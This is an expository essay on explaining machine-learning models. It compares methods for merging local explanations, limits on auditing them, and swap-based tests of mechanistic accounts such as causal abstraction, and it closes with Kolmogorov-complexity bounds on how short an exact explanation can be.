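Join and cut can both damage a cover. If two age ranges don't meet, join by definition includes all the ages between them, which neither original rule covered. Cut can leave inputs without a rule. In one example from Setzu and colleagues, a rule accepts managers aged 20 or over who ask for more than €8,000, and a more faithful rule denies unemployed people aged 25 or over who ask for at least €10,000. (The currency is only for illustration.) After the cut, the first rule applies only to managers aged 20 to 25 who ask for between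 €8,000 and €10,000. It no longer covers a 30-year-old manager asking for €12,000, and neither does the other rule, which never applied to managers.

Setzu and colleagues acknowledge that the finished rules are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. When no rule fits an input, a default outcome applies, and when several rules conflict, the most accurate one applies. The rules therefore fail the conditions of no gaps and agreement, and a selection rule added at the end makes up for this.

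The results are still good by the usual standard, fidelity, which is the share of held-out inputs on which the rules and the classifier give the same answer. For a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, GLocalX reduced about 6,800 local rules to five, which matched the network's prediction for 91.2% of people. Across eight combinations of dataset and classifier, fidelity ranged from 75.9% to 91.2%, with between two and 26 rules.

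Setzu and colleagues also tested the most direct way to add up local explanations, which is to keep all of them. This did worse than merging in every case, with fidelity between 62.7% and 88.0%. On data about criminal reoffending, 1,515 local rules matched a neural network 62.7% of the time, while three merged rules matched it 75.9% of the time. Rules that were accurate around the inputs they came from evidently gave wrong answers further away. More local explanations therefore don't guarantee a better account of the whole if they are applied over regions that are too large.

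There is also little evidence that starting from local explanations improves fidelity. A conventional rule-learning program, trained directly on the income network's outputs, used 100 rules and matched the network on 92.9% of people. GLocalX's advantage is a much shorter list of rules. Because it assigns a default outcome to every input its rules don't cover, its fidelity scores don't show how many inputs the rules covered.

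### How often do the rules conflict?

*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer picture of overlaps. It uses local explanations to find sets of features that are often important together. Using only those features, it then draws boxes around inputs of the same predicted class and picks a small collection of boxes that covers the sample. For one type of iris, a box might be "petal length from 4.8 to 6.7 cm and petal width from 1.6 to 2.4 cm". The boxes never extend beyond values that occurred in the data.

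Finding the smallest set of boxes that fits even a finite sample is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case, so the paper uses an approximate method. Across 14 tasks, with 50 neural networks for each, the average F1 score ranged from 0.41 to 0.96. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when rules give wrong answers or when no rule applies.

For comparison, Müller and colleagues collected anchors until these covered as much of the sample as possible. Their average F1 scores on new inputs ranged from 0.54 to 0.96. The anchors scored higher than CFIRE on eight of the 14 tasks but sometimes needed several times as many rules. On a set of home-loan applications, about 68 anchors scored 0.89 and about 14 CFIRE rules scored 0.86. When Müller and colleagues allowed only as many anchors as there were CFIRE rules, the anchors for 564 of the 700 networks either had no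 rule for at least one class or did no better than chance.

In a follow-up paper, *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2026) measured how often CFIRE's rules for different classes apply to the same input. The average ranged from about 2% to 88% of test inputs, depending on the task and the local method. With one local method on the home-loan data, the F1 score was 0.87, yet 79% of the inputs satisfied rules for both possible outcomes. For an applicant in that group, one rule would explain an approval and another would explain a refusal. CFIRE makes its prediction by choosing whichever matching rule was more accurate on the sample. A good score can therefore depend heavily on this tie-break, which isn't part of any local explanation.

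Some of this conflict is easy to remove. When the researchers deleted rules that never won a tie-break, the number of ambiguous inputs fell by 5% to 21% on average, without changing any predictions on the sample. Allowing up to a 5% relative loss of accuracy on the sample cut ambiguity by 32% to 47%, and the average F1 score on new inputs hardly changed. But on one artificial dataset, 30% to 50% of inputs stayed ambiguous after pruning. Müller and colleagues think some tasks inherently produce overlapping regions.

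### A theory of what the system has done so far

CoBoT, the Constructive Box Theorizer, prevents most of these conflicts. *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, by Müller, Toborek and colleagues, bases it on the work of Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science. In his view, called constructive empiricism, a scientific theory has to be empirically adequate, meaning that it fits the observable facts, but it doesn't have to be true about things nobody can observe. Scientists can choose between adequate theories by how useful they are.

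For a classifier, Müller and his co-authors turn this into three requirements. The theory must agree with every output observed so far, predict new outputs well enough for its user, and allow an algorithm to revise it when a new observation contradicts it. CoBoT meets them by processing inputs one at a time:

1. It runs a local explanation method on the input and keeps the few most important features, up to a maximum of k.
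2. It looks up the collection of boxes for that exact set of features, or starts a new collection.
3. If the input falls in a box with the correct label, nothing changes.
4. If it falls in a box with the wrong label, CoBoT breaks the box up into its individual observations and rebuilds larger boxes from them.
5. If it falls outside every box, CoBoT creates a box for it alone and tries to merge that box with others.

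CoBoT never makes a merge that would cause two boxes in the same collection to overlap. Boxes from different collections can overlap, but they don't conflict because the important features determine which collection to use.

One run used a network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes. After 1,671 observations and 328 revisions, the theory had 72 boxes in 18 collections. The boxes covered 89% of new inputs and gave the right answer for 87% of all new inputs, so they were nearly always correct when they applied. With better settings, accuracy reached at least 97% on each of three datasets. Most other combinations of settings scored between 74% and 96%.

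Allowing more features per box often made the theories worse. With up to six features and one of the local methods, the theory of a network that classifies dried beans needed 588 boxes and was right for only 74% of new inputs. Of those boxes, 283 contained a single observation, which made them entries in a lookup table. On a breast cancer dataset, LIME found no feature in favour of the predicted class for more than half of the inputs, and accuracy fell to about 47%.

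CoBoT's failures are mostly visible, which is an advantage over GLocalX. An input outside every box gets the answer "not covered" instead of a default guess, so a user knows which inputs the theory doesn't cover. But the theory doesn't include the rule for selecting which collection applies to a new input. That requires running the local explanation method on the classifier itself, so someone who had all 72 boxes but no access to the network couldn't reliably use them to predict its outputs.

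Fitting past observations also falls short of van Fraassen's own standard, empirical adequacy, which concerns all observable facts, including those that nobody happens to observe. A deterministic system's output on any input is observable, since anyone with access can run it. An empirically adequate theory of the system would therefore have to be right about every input, as a complete explanation would. CoBoT guarantees perfect consistency only on inputs it has already processed.

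### When local explanations extend to new inputs

How far can anyone trust a set of local explanations beyond the inputs used to build it? Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, give a statistical answer. They measure quality with "mirrored neighbourhood fidelity", which, despite its name, is an error and so should be small:

MNF = E over x from D, and x′ from Nₓ, of (gₓ′(x) − f(x))²

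To compute this measure, one draws a realistic input x from the distribution D, draws a nearby point x′, and tests the explanation made for x′ on x. The more common measure instead tests the explanation for x on x′, which may be an artificial input unlike anything the system was trained on.

Their theorem bounds this error on new inputs by the error on the m inputs used to fit the explanations, plus a penalty. Nagarajan and Li (2021), in a shorter account of the work, describe the penalty as the product of two factors. One is the complexity of the simple models, which for linear models shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The other, ρ, measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if the neighbourhoods are all the same and can reach √m if they are completely separate.

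The product shows when adding data helps. If the neighbourhoods coincide, the penalty is proportional to 1/√m, so with 10,000 inputs it is a hundredth of its starting size. If they are separate, the two factors cancel and the penalty never shrinks. Each explanation then depends on the few inputs in its own neighbourhood, and its accuracy there is no guide to accuracy elsewhere. This is close to the case of parity, where each local explanation covers one input and gives no information about the next.

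In experiments with neural networks on several standard prediction tasks, Nagarajan and Li report that ρ could grow as slowly as about m^0.2 without the explanations fitting too badly. With m = 10,000 inputs, ρ would be about 6, far below the maximum of 100. But they add that their bounds become prohibitively large when inputs have many dimensions. The measure is an average over D, so it does not limit the worst-case error.

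### Why small regions are hard to check

Li and his co-authors assume that whoever fits the explanations is trying to get them right. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider a company that might invent its explanations. An auditor sees n randomly drawn inputs, with the system's yes-or-no decision and a local explanation for each, but has no other access to the system. As in the conditions above, each explanation consists of a region Rₓ and a simple classifier gₓ.

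The local loss of an explanation is the share of inputs in its region on which gₓ and the system disagree. The auditor chooses a threshold γ, say 10%, and tries to estimate what proportion of explanations have a loss above it. This requires other cases that fall in the same regions. If an explanation covers one applicant in a million, a sample of a thousand applicants will probably contain nobody else to test it on, so the auditor couldn't tell if the company's explanation was false.

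Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no auditing method can avoid this difficulty. Let λ be the probability that a random input falls in the smallest region. For any auditing method, there are a system and a set of explanations for which the estimate has at least a one-in-three chance of being wrong unless the number of cases is roughly proportional to 1/λ. This is true even if every explanation is as simple as an anchor, which assigns the same answer to every input in a box-shaped region.

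They also describe a method that succeeds with a number of cases of the order of

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε₁ is the permitted relative error in the threshold and ε₂ is the permitted error in the estimated proportion. If λ is one in a thousand and both γ and ε₁ are 0.1, the second term is already ten million. Passing this audit would show only that most explanations match the system's decisions in most of their regions. It wouldn't show that they were free of misleading omissions, or that the regions covered every input.

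An auditor who could choose the inputs, or look at the system's code and weights, might do much better, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend giving auditors more access. They argue that without it, users who pool their decisions and explanations will never verify explanations of complex systems with many inputs. Anchors for tables with few columns are an exception, because each anchor can cover a large region.

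The region that a local explanation covers can be tiny even when the system is simple. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the inputs lie on three spheres with the same centre and slightly different radii, and each sphere is equally likely. The system outputs −1 on the middle sphere and +1 on the other two. Suppose a linear classifier explains the output at a point on the outer sphere and applies within a ball around that point. They prove that either the explanation is wrong on at least a sixth of the inputs in the ball or the ball contains at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of all inputs, where d is the number of dimensions.

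With 21 dimensions, that fraction is about one in 3.5 billion. Since the outer sphere holds a third of the inputs, covering it would take more than a billion reasonably accurate explanations of this kind. Yet anyone who measures an input's distance from the centre can tell which sphere it is on and therefore what the system will output.

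## What does an account of the whole system add, and is there only one?

The rule about distance from the centre gives the right output for every point on the three spheres, but it doesn't specify how the system produces that output. The system might measure the distance or look each point up in an enormous stored list. An account of the whole system can describe the function it computes, how it computes it, or both, and writers use the word "functional" for all three kinds of account.

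### Three things called functional

A device that receives three digits a, b and c and outputs their sum has 1,000 possible inputs, from (0, 0, 0) to (9, 9, 9).

The function it computes is a + b + c. The philosopher Frances Egan calls an explanation at this level "function-theoretic" because it identifies the mathematical function and leaves out the machinery. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr described three levels at which people can study an information-processing system. The top level, which he called computational, covers what function the system computes and why it should compute that function rather than another.

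The algorithm is the procedure for getting from input to output. The device could add a and b and then add c, or add b and c and then add a. Marr's middle level covers the algorithm and the way the system represents its data, and his bottom level is the physical implementation.

Another question is what role each part plays. In the 1970s, the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed explaining what a system can do by breaking it down into simpler abilities and showing how their organisation produces the whole. On an assembly line, for example, each station's function is its contribution to the finished product. The "new mechanists", a more recent group of philosophers of science, also want to identify the physical parts responsible. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes their approach as finding a mechanism's parts and activities, and then the organisation through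 which these produce the behaviour. For the adding device, that means finding the component that stores a + b and the wires that carry its value to the next step.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency in computer systems, which partly overlap with these distinctions. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm the whole system carries out, so Creel's "functional" corresponds to Marr's middle level and not to Egan's function. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm, which is closest to the roles of the parts. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the machine and data used. It would include the batch sizes that changed a language model's replies through rounding.

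Someone with the full lookup table for the adding device knows its function but has none of Creel's three kinds of transparency. By contrast, an engineer with a trained neural network can read every line of code and record every number in a run without knowing the algorithm or having a short description of the function.

### Does looking inside help with new inputs?

Looking inside a system can be useful even if its function determines every output, because for most trained networks nobody knows the function and nobody can test every input. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that people can anticipate what a system will do with novel inputs only if they have insight into its functional organisation, meaning how its working parts operate together. They call an explanation of the entire organisation "holistic". Many methods that the literature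 calls global explain much less than this. A partial dependence plot, for instance, shows how the output varies with one feature but reveals nothing about the parts.

One of their examples is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. According to Kästner and Crook, ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted this mistake, and highlighting the label as important doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers studying the network found units that responded to both images and text. Once they knew about these units, they could easily explain and predict the mistake.

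One reply is that this insight also comes from a sample of inputs. Researchers usually work out what a unit does by looking at images that activate it, and an image they haven't tried might activate it for some other reason. For example, a group of units in the image classifier InceptionV1 seemed to detect curves, but they might have been responding to a limited set of curved objects. Chris Olah and his colleagues therefore tested them on artificial curves with different fills and colours. They also set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, following their account of how the original worked, and it responded to the same images in much the same way. These tests were demanding, but they still used a finite set of images.

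The reply is weaker when the explanation follows from the weights. For example, the weights of the absolute-value network show that its output is max(0, x) + max(0, −x). By algebra, that equals |x| for every number, which no sample of outputs could establish. Olah and his colleagues also read the weights of their curve detector, which has more than 50,000 parameters, and found an algorithm they could describe in a few sentences. But they couldn't give a similar proof that the units detect curves, because there is no agreed mathematical definition of a curve in a photograph.

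Even without a proof, inspecting the inside of a system can reveal things that output tests miss. Suppose the adding device has a fault that makes it output 0 for (7, 7, 7). Someone who tests 100 of its 1,000 inputs at random has a 90% chance of missing the fault. An engineer who opens the device might notice a component that addition doesn't need.

Kästner and Crook's "only" is still too strong. After seeing a few dozen sums, a person could guess that the device adds and correctly predict nearly all its other outputs without opening it. Their claim is more plausible for systems like CLIP, where many guesses fit the outputs people have seen but predict different outputs for the next input.

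Any explanation may also fail to match the system it explains. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) discusses an argument by Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma that explaining an opaque system only moves the problem, because people then need a reason to believe the explanation, and then a reason to believe that reason. Buijsman replies that the regress stops with methods whose accuracy isn't in question. For example, anyone can check a counterfactual explanation by running the system on the changed input. He accepts that linear approximations and decision trees may be inaccurate. The claim that a certain unit detects curves or stores a + b may also be inaccurate, so such claims need their own tests.

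### Causes or mathematics?

The usual test is to change something inside the system and look at the output. This seems to assume that the parts of a network cause its output, and Erasmus and his co-authors describe the signals between a network's layers as causal interactions. Buijsman (2026) disagrees in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*. A computer chip contains causes, but he argues that people want an explanation of the function or the software, which could run on any suitable machine. He considers both abstract objects, so strictly speaking nothing inside them causes anything.

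Buijsman keeps most of the usual method by replacing causation with counterfactual dependence, meaning that the output could have been different if the input or an internal value had been different. But this dependence can run both ways. Methods for finding counterfactual explanations start with a desired output and work out the nearest input that gives it, yet nobody thinks the output explains the input. Buijsman uses the order of execution to determine the direction of explanation, since any machine running the software has to process the input before producing the output.

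Treating the system as a mathematical object suits an explanation that has to cover every input, because a theorem about a function applies even to inputs that no machine will ever receive. Buijsman holds that a machine gives the same answers as the abstract system as long as the code has no bugs and the hardware doesn't malfunction. But in the rounding experiments, the same weights produced different text on different hardware, even though nothing malfunctioned. The abstract system matches the machine only if its definition includes the order of every addition.

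### The clock and the pizza

A device that adds from the left gives the same output as one that adds from the right on all 1,000 inputs. For (1, 2, 3), both output 6, but the left-first device starts with 1 + 2 = 3 and the right-first device starts with 2 + 3 = 5. As with the two ways of computing an absolute value, you can't tell from the outputs alone which algorithm a device uses.

The same thing happens in trained networks. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and wrap around at 59. Clocks do this at 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

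Some networks used the clock algorithm, which places each number on a circle and adds the angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The total is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

Other networks used a method that the researchers call the pizza algorithm. It also places the numbers on a circle, but then finds the point halfway between them, inside the circle. For 10 and 3, this midpoint lies on the line from half past twelve, through the centre, to half past six. The midpoints of 11 and 2, and of every other pair that adds up to 1, are on the same line. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to. The points closest to a given line form two opposite slices of the circle, which is where the name comes from.

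Both algorithms give every candidate answer c a score and choose the highest:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is 2πk/59, where k is a whole number from 1 to 58 that sets how the numbers are arranged around the circle. Both scores are highest when c is the correct answer. The extra factor in the pizza score can't change which answer scores highest, because it is the same for every c and, since 59 is odd, never exactly zero. In exact arithmetic, the two formulas give the same answer for all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

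The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm fragile. If two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines cross, and the factor can fall below 3% of its maximum. A network can compensate by using several circles with different values of k. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of answers right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

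The networks differed in several measurable ways. In the pizza network, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on the distance between a and b, as the formula predicts, while in the clock network it did not. When single circles in the pizza network were isolated, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. The clock algorithm needs multiplication, which a transformer's attention mechanism can perform, but the pizza network had a simplified attention mechanism. Other networks ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm at once or used more complicated methods.

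All but one of these tests used the networks' scores, so whether the two networks compute the same function depends on what counts as the output. The ideal clock and pizza algorithms compute the same function if the output is the final answer, but not if it is the full list of scores.

The number of algorithms also depends on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about identifying a number from its remainders. In one pizza network, a group of neurons favoured answers about four apart. Such a group can't identify the answer alone, but several groups with different spacings can. Under this description, the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out one algorithm.

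### Testing an account by swapping internal states

Zhong and colleagues designed their tests for one task, whereas causal abstraction is a general framework for testing whether a system carries out a proposed algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) present it as an answer to the old philosophical question of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation.

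Suppose someone believes that the adding device adds from the left. The test goes as follows:

1. Write the account as a chain of variables: s = a + b, then output = s + c.
2. Propose where the device stores s, for example in a certain memory cell.
3. Run the device on one input, called the base, such as (1, 2, 3). The cell should hold 3.
4. Run it on another input, called the source, such as (5, 0, 4), and record what the cell holds. It should be 5.
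5. Run the base again, but overwrite the cell with the value from the source.
6. Compare the output with the account's prediction, which is 5 + 3 = 8.

Suppose the device adds from the right, so the cell holds b + c. The source then gives 0 + 4 = 4, and the swap produces 1 + 4 = 5 instead of 8. This one swap refutes the account, even though the account fitted all 1,000 ordinary inputs.

A complete test with 1,000 bases and 1,000 sources would include all one million possible swaps. For larger systems, researchers test a sample of swaps and report the share that produce the predicted result, called interchange intervention accuracy.

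The general definition uses two maps. One, τ, translates states of the low-level system L into states of the high-level account H. The other, ω, translates each change to L into a change to H. For every change i in the chosen set, the account must satisfy

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

If we change the system and then translate the result into the account's terms, we must get the same answer as if we translate the change first and then use the account to work out the result.

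Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that receives four bits and checks whether "the first two match" and "the last two match" are both true or both false. Two internal units compare the first two bits. One is positive only when the first bit is larger, and the other only when the second is larger, so the two units are equal exactly when the bits match. The high-level variable "the first two match" corresponds to this pair of units, and "the last two match" corresponds to a similar pair. Four more units have no counterpart in the account, but the account is still correct about every swap it covers.

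An account can also leave out too much. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) points out that a network's set of input-output pairs is a causal model with two variables, and is a causal abstraction of the network. This lookup table therefore passes the test without any swaps of internal variables, because it has none.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Passing would mean more if only one detailed account could pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Its complete lookup table has four rows, apart from random noise that the researchers could add to the inputs.

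They searched in two ways. In the first, they started from the network and looked for circuits, which are subsets of its units and connections that compute XOR on their own. They found 85 that do so perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with its activity. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

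Starting from algorithms instead, the researchers wrote down two ways to build XOR from simpler gates and searched the network for locations where swaps had exactly the results each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had such locations, 159 in total, even after the researchers discarded any that were just smaller versions of another.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect locations rose from eight to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect location, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates.

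A circuit that computes XOR after everything else has been removed does not necessarily produce the output in the intact network, so many of the 45,543 interpretations may describe only what a fragment could do, not what the network does. The 159 locations from the other search are harder to dismiss because they passed swap tests in the intact network.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that a network can have several explanations. If an explanation only has to help people predict or control a system, several can be equally good. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. But people who ask how a network computes XOR usually expect one answer. The researchers doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would provide one, because it seems arbitrary to reject a completely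 different explanation for using one extra unit, and because simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

### When the mapping does the work

Many networks spread a quantity such as a + b over several units. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, which converts a layer's activity into a new set of variables. They swap one of these variables and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search, a popular method, uses training to look for the map that makes the most swaps turn out as the account predicts.

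A third adding device shows that such a map can make a false account pass. The device has three internal units. Unit p adds all three digits in one step, q stores a copy of a, and r stores a copy of c. The device outputs the value in p, so q and r have no effect on the output.

We can test whether this device adds from the left by defining s as p − r, which always equals a + b. The value of s is 3 for the base (1, 2, 3) and 5 for the source (5, 0, 4). Swapping in the 5 and leaving r at 3 sets p to 5 + 3, so the device outputs 8, as the account predicts. To test whether it adds from the right, we define t as p − q, which always equals b + c. Swapping in the source's value of 4 and leaving q at 1 sets p to 5, as that account predicts. Both accounts pass all million swaps, even though the device never adds two digits first.

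Geiger and his co-authors give a similar example with their matching task. A system that computes the final answer from all four bits in one step, and separately records whether the first two match, translates exactly into the circuit that compares each pair first. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out more generally that exact agreement under corresponding changes doesn't determine where in a system each high-level variable is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can be more than one alignment map between the same system and account.

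The maps in the adding example only subtract one unit from another. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be as complicated as one likes. They proved that any algorithm for a task then passes the swap test on any network that performs the task, under four further assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite;
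- no layer loses information about the input;
- in every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.

These assumptions suggest why the result holds. If a layer's state identifies the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input and calculate any variable in the algorithm. After a swap, the map can supply an internal state that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network only has to store the input and produce the answer.

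Experiments showed that a computer can find such maps. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to supply "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested whether an algorithm for this task aligned with models from the Pythia family. With complicated maps, 100% of swaps came out as predicted in untrained models with random weights. The algorithm also aligned with small trained models that couldn't do the task. With linear maps, alignment was close to perfect only in a fully trained model.

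The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a reasonable amount of data or that it would work on new inputs. In a version of the matching task, one proposed algorithm stayed at around 50% accuracy with every kind of map tested, although the researchers suspect that their most complicated map wasn't powerful enough. Still, because an account can score perfectly on a model with random weights, a high score alone isn't evidence for it.

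### Putnam's rock

Philosophers had met this problem long before. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system carries out every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B while a rock warming in the sun passes through four different physical states. If we label the rock's first and third states "A" and its second and fourth "B", the rock has gone through the automaton's steps. Since this method works for any automaton, we would learn nothing from the claim that a system carries out a particular computation.

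*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) replies that relabelling a wall's states afterwards can't make it produce independent outputs in response to different inputs. This reply works for walls and rocks but doesn't cover neural networks, which do respond differently to different inputs.

David Chalmers replied by requiring more structure. As Geiger and colleagues describe his view, a computation's state is a list of values instead of a single label. A physical system carries out the computation only if it divides into parts that correspond to these values and affect one another as the computation's rules specify. The rock doesn't qualify because nobody has found such parts in it.

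Swap tests apply this requirement by checking what would happen if one part had a different value. But Chalmers's reply depends on what counts as a part. In the third adding device, p − r behaves exactly like a part that stores a + b. If any mathematical combination of units can be a part, Putnam's problem arises again for networks, even though the test covers what would have happened as well as what did.

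### Which mappings should count?

The strictest proposal, constructive abstraction, requires each high-level variable to have its own group of units, with no mixing between groups. It rules out both false accounts of the third adding device. Those accounts predict outputs of 8 and 5, but when any selection of whole units is swapped, the device outputs either the base's total, 6, or the source's total, 9.

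But this rule can also reject correct accounts. Suppose a device computes (a + b) × c using two units, u = a + b + c and v = a + b − c, and outputs (u² − v²)/4. For (1, 2, 3), u is 6, v is 0 and the output is 9. Neither unit stores a + b, but (u + v)/2 equals it. If we replace this value with 5 from the source and keep c at 3, u becomes 8, v becomes 2 and the output becomes 15, which is 5 × 3. It seems reasonable to say that the device multiplies a + b by c, but the strict rule doesn't allow this account.

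Most researchers compromise by allowing only linear maps, often just rotations. The 2025 theorem doesn't apply under this restriction, but the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they sometimes don't. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because researchers may miss what a network does if they allow only linear maps, but can find anything if they allow every map.

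Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that correctly writes "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys". They add one neuron that registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the model's behaviour. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction in the network that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Swaps using this map then make it look as though the subject's gender determines whether the model writes "is" or "are", though the model never uses gender for this.

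Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. Using linear maps, they found parasite features in unaltered networks, in one task on grammatical agreement and one on two-digit addition. They conclude that an account must pass the swap test to be faithful, but that passing isn't enough.

Another option is to allow complicated maps but penalize their complexity. Researchers faced the same choice earlier with probes, small models trained to read information out of a network's activity, and never agreed on how much complexity to allow. Testing the same map family on an untrained network is a useful control, since any account that passes there does so because of the map. This control wouldn't detect every parasite feature, because some depend on directions that only training creates.

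Geiger and his co-authors recommend judging these questions by generalisation and prediction. A map that works only for the swaps used to find it is probably overfitted to them. This test makes sense for the overfitted maps in the 2025 theorem, but the false accounts of the third adding device generalise to every input and every swap.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an account should also justify what it leaves out. In the adding device, disabling unit r by setting it to zero leaves the output at 6 on the input (1, 2, 3), which suggests that r does nothing. Someone who defines s as p − r can still defend the left-first account by claiming that the change both lowered c from 3 to 0 and raised a + b from 3 to 6. The arithmetic is consistent because the map translates every possible state of the device. No experiment can refute this description unless people first agree on which changes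 count as changing one thing at a time.

All three accounts give the correct sum for each of the 1,000 inputs, so the choice among them makes no difference for predicting outputs. But it matters to an engineer who wants to simplify the device and needs to know whether they can remove unit r.

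## How short can an explanation be if it must be right about every input?

Removing units q and r from the third adding device leaves a smaller device that still gives the right sum for all 1,000 inputs. One function can therefore have a long description and a short one. If the same is true of a large neural network, an explanation could be right about every input and still be much shorter than the network.

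Cynthia Rudin's argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) seems to rule out an explanation that is right about every input. She reasons that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model and so make the model unnecessary. She concludes that explanations of a black box, a model whose workings people can't follow, cannot have perfect fidelity and may be wrong for some inputs. For decisions such as bail and parole, she recommends models that people can understand from the start.

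### Same function, different description

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that if an explanation fully captured how a model makes decisions, its predictions would equal the model's. Such an explanation would compute the same function as the model, but it could still be much shorter, because descriptions of the same function can differ enormously in length. The repeated tent map, for example, has a million linear pieces but can be described in three sentences.

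Rudin writes in a parenthesis that in such cases the original model would be interpretable. This is a fair point about the function, but a person looking at the weights might not know that a short description exists, and would have to find it before they could do without the model. Her argument shows what would follow if someone found a short and exact explanation, but it doesn't rule out finding one.

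Rudin also worries that an explanation can match a model's outputs while relying on different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, and race was important in that model. As *The Secrets of Machine Learning* points out, this doesn't show that COMPAS uses race, because a fitted model can use race in place of correlated features such as age and criminal history.

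This mistake is possible only because the explanation has to match the scores of real defendants and nobody else. Suppose a system looks only at previous convictions, and race and convictions are perfectly correlated in the available records. A rule based on race would then match the system on every record, but it would fail on the first person who didn't fit that pattern. The full input space includes every combination of race and convictions, so no rule whose answers depend on race could match this system on all of it. An explanation that is right about every input therefore can't be wrong about which features affect the output, though it can still misdescribe how the system computes that output.

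### The shortest program

To ask how short an exact explanation can be, we need a measure of length that doesn't depend on how someone happened to write the system down. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function:

K(g) = min { |p| : U(p, x) = g(x) for all x in X }

Here p is a program, |p| is its length, and U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Choosing a different U, like choosing a different programming language, changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages.

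Rao's "complexity gap theorem" concerns a system f and an explanation g that is shorter by more than a constant c, which depends only on U. If K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) differs from f(x) on at least one input. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose that g matched f on every input. Then g and f would be the same function.
2. The shortest program for g, which has K(g) bits, would therefore also compute f.
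3. So K(f) could be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is shorter.

The shortest program for f is right about every input, so the minimum length of an exact explanation is K(f). The theorem rules out explanations shorter than that program, but it allows one far shorter than a network's weights. For example, a network that adds two numbers and wraps around at 59 might have 100,000 weights of 32 bits each, which take 3.2 million bits to write down. The instruction "(a + b) mod 59" takes a little over a hundred bits. Rao takes the theorem to mean that nobody can perfectly explain a model with anything simpler than the model itself, which is true only if "the model" means the function.

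For most networks nobody knows what the limit is, because no program can compute K for every function. If one could, another program could use it to go through the functions in order, find the first with a complexity above a million bits, and compute that function. This second program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would compute a function that has no program shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

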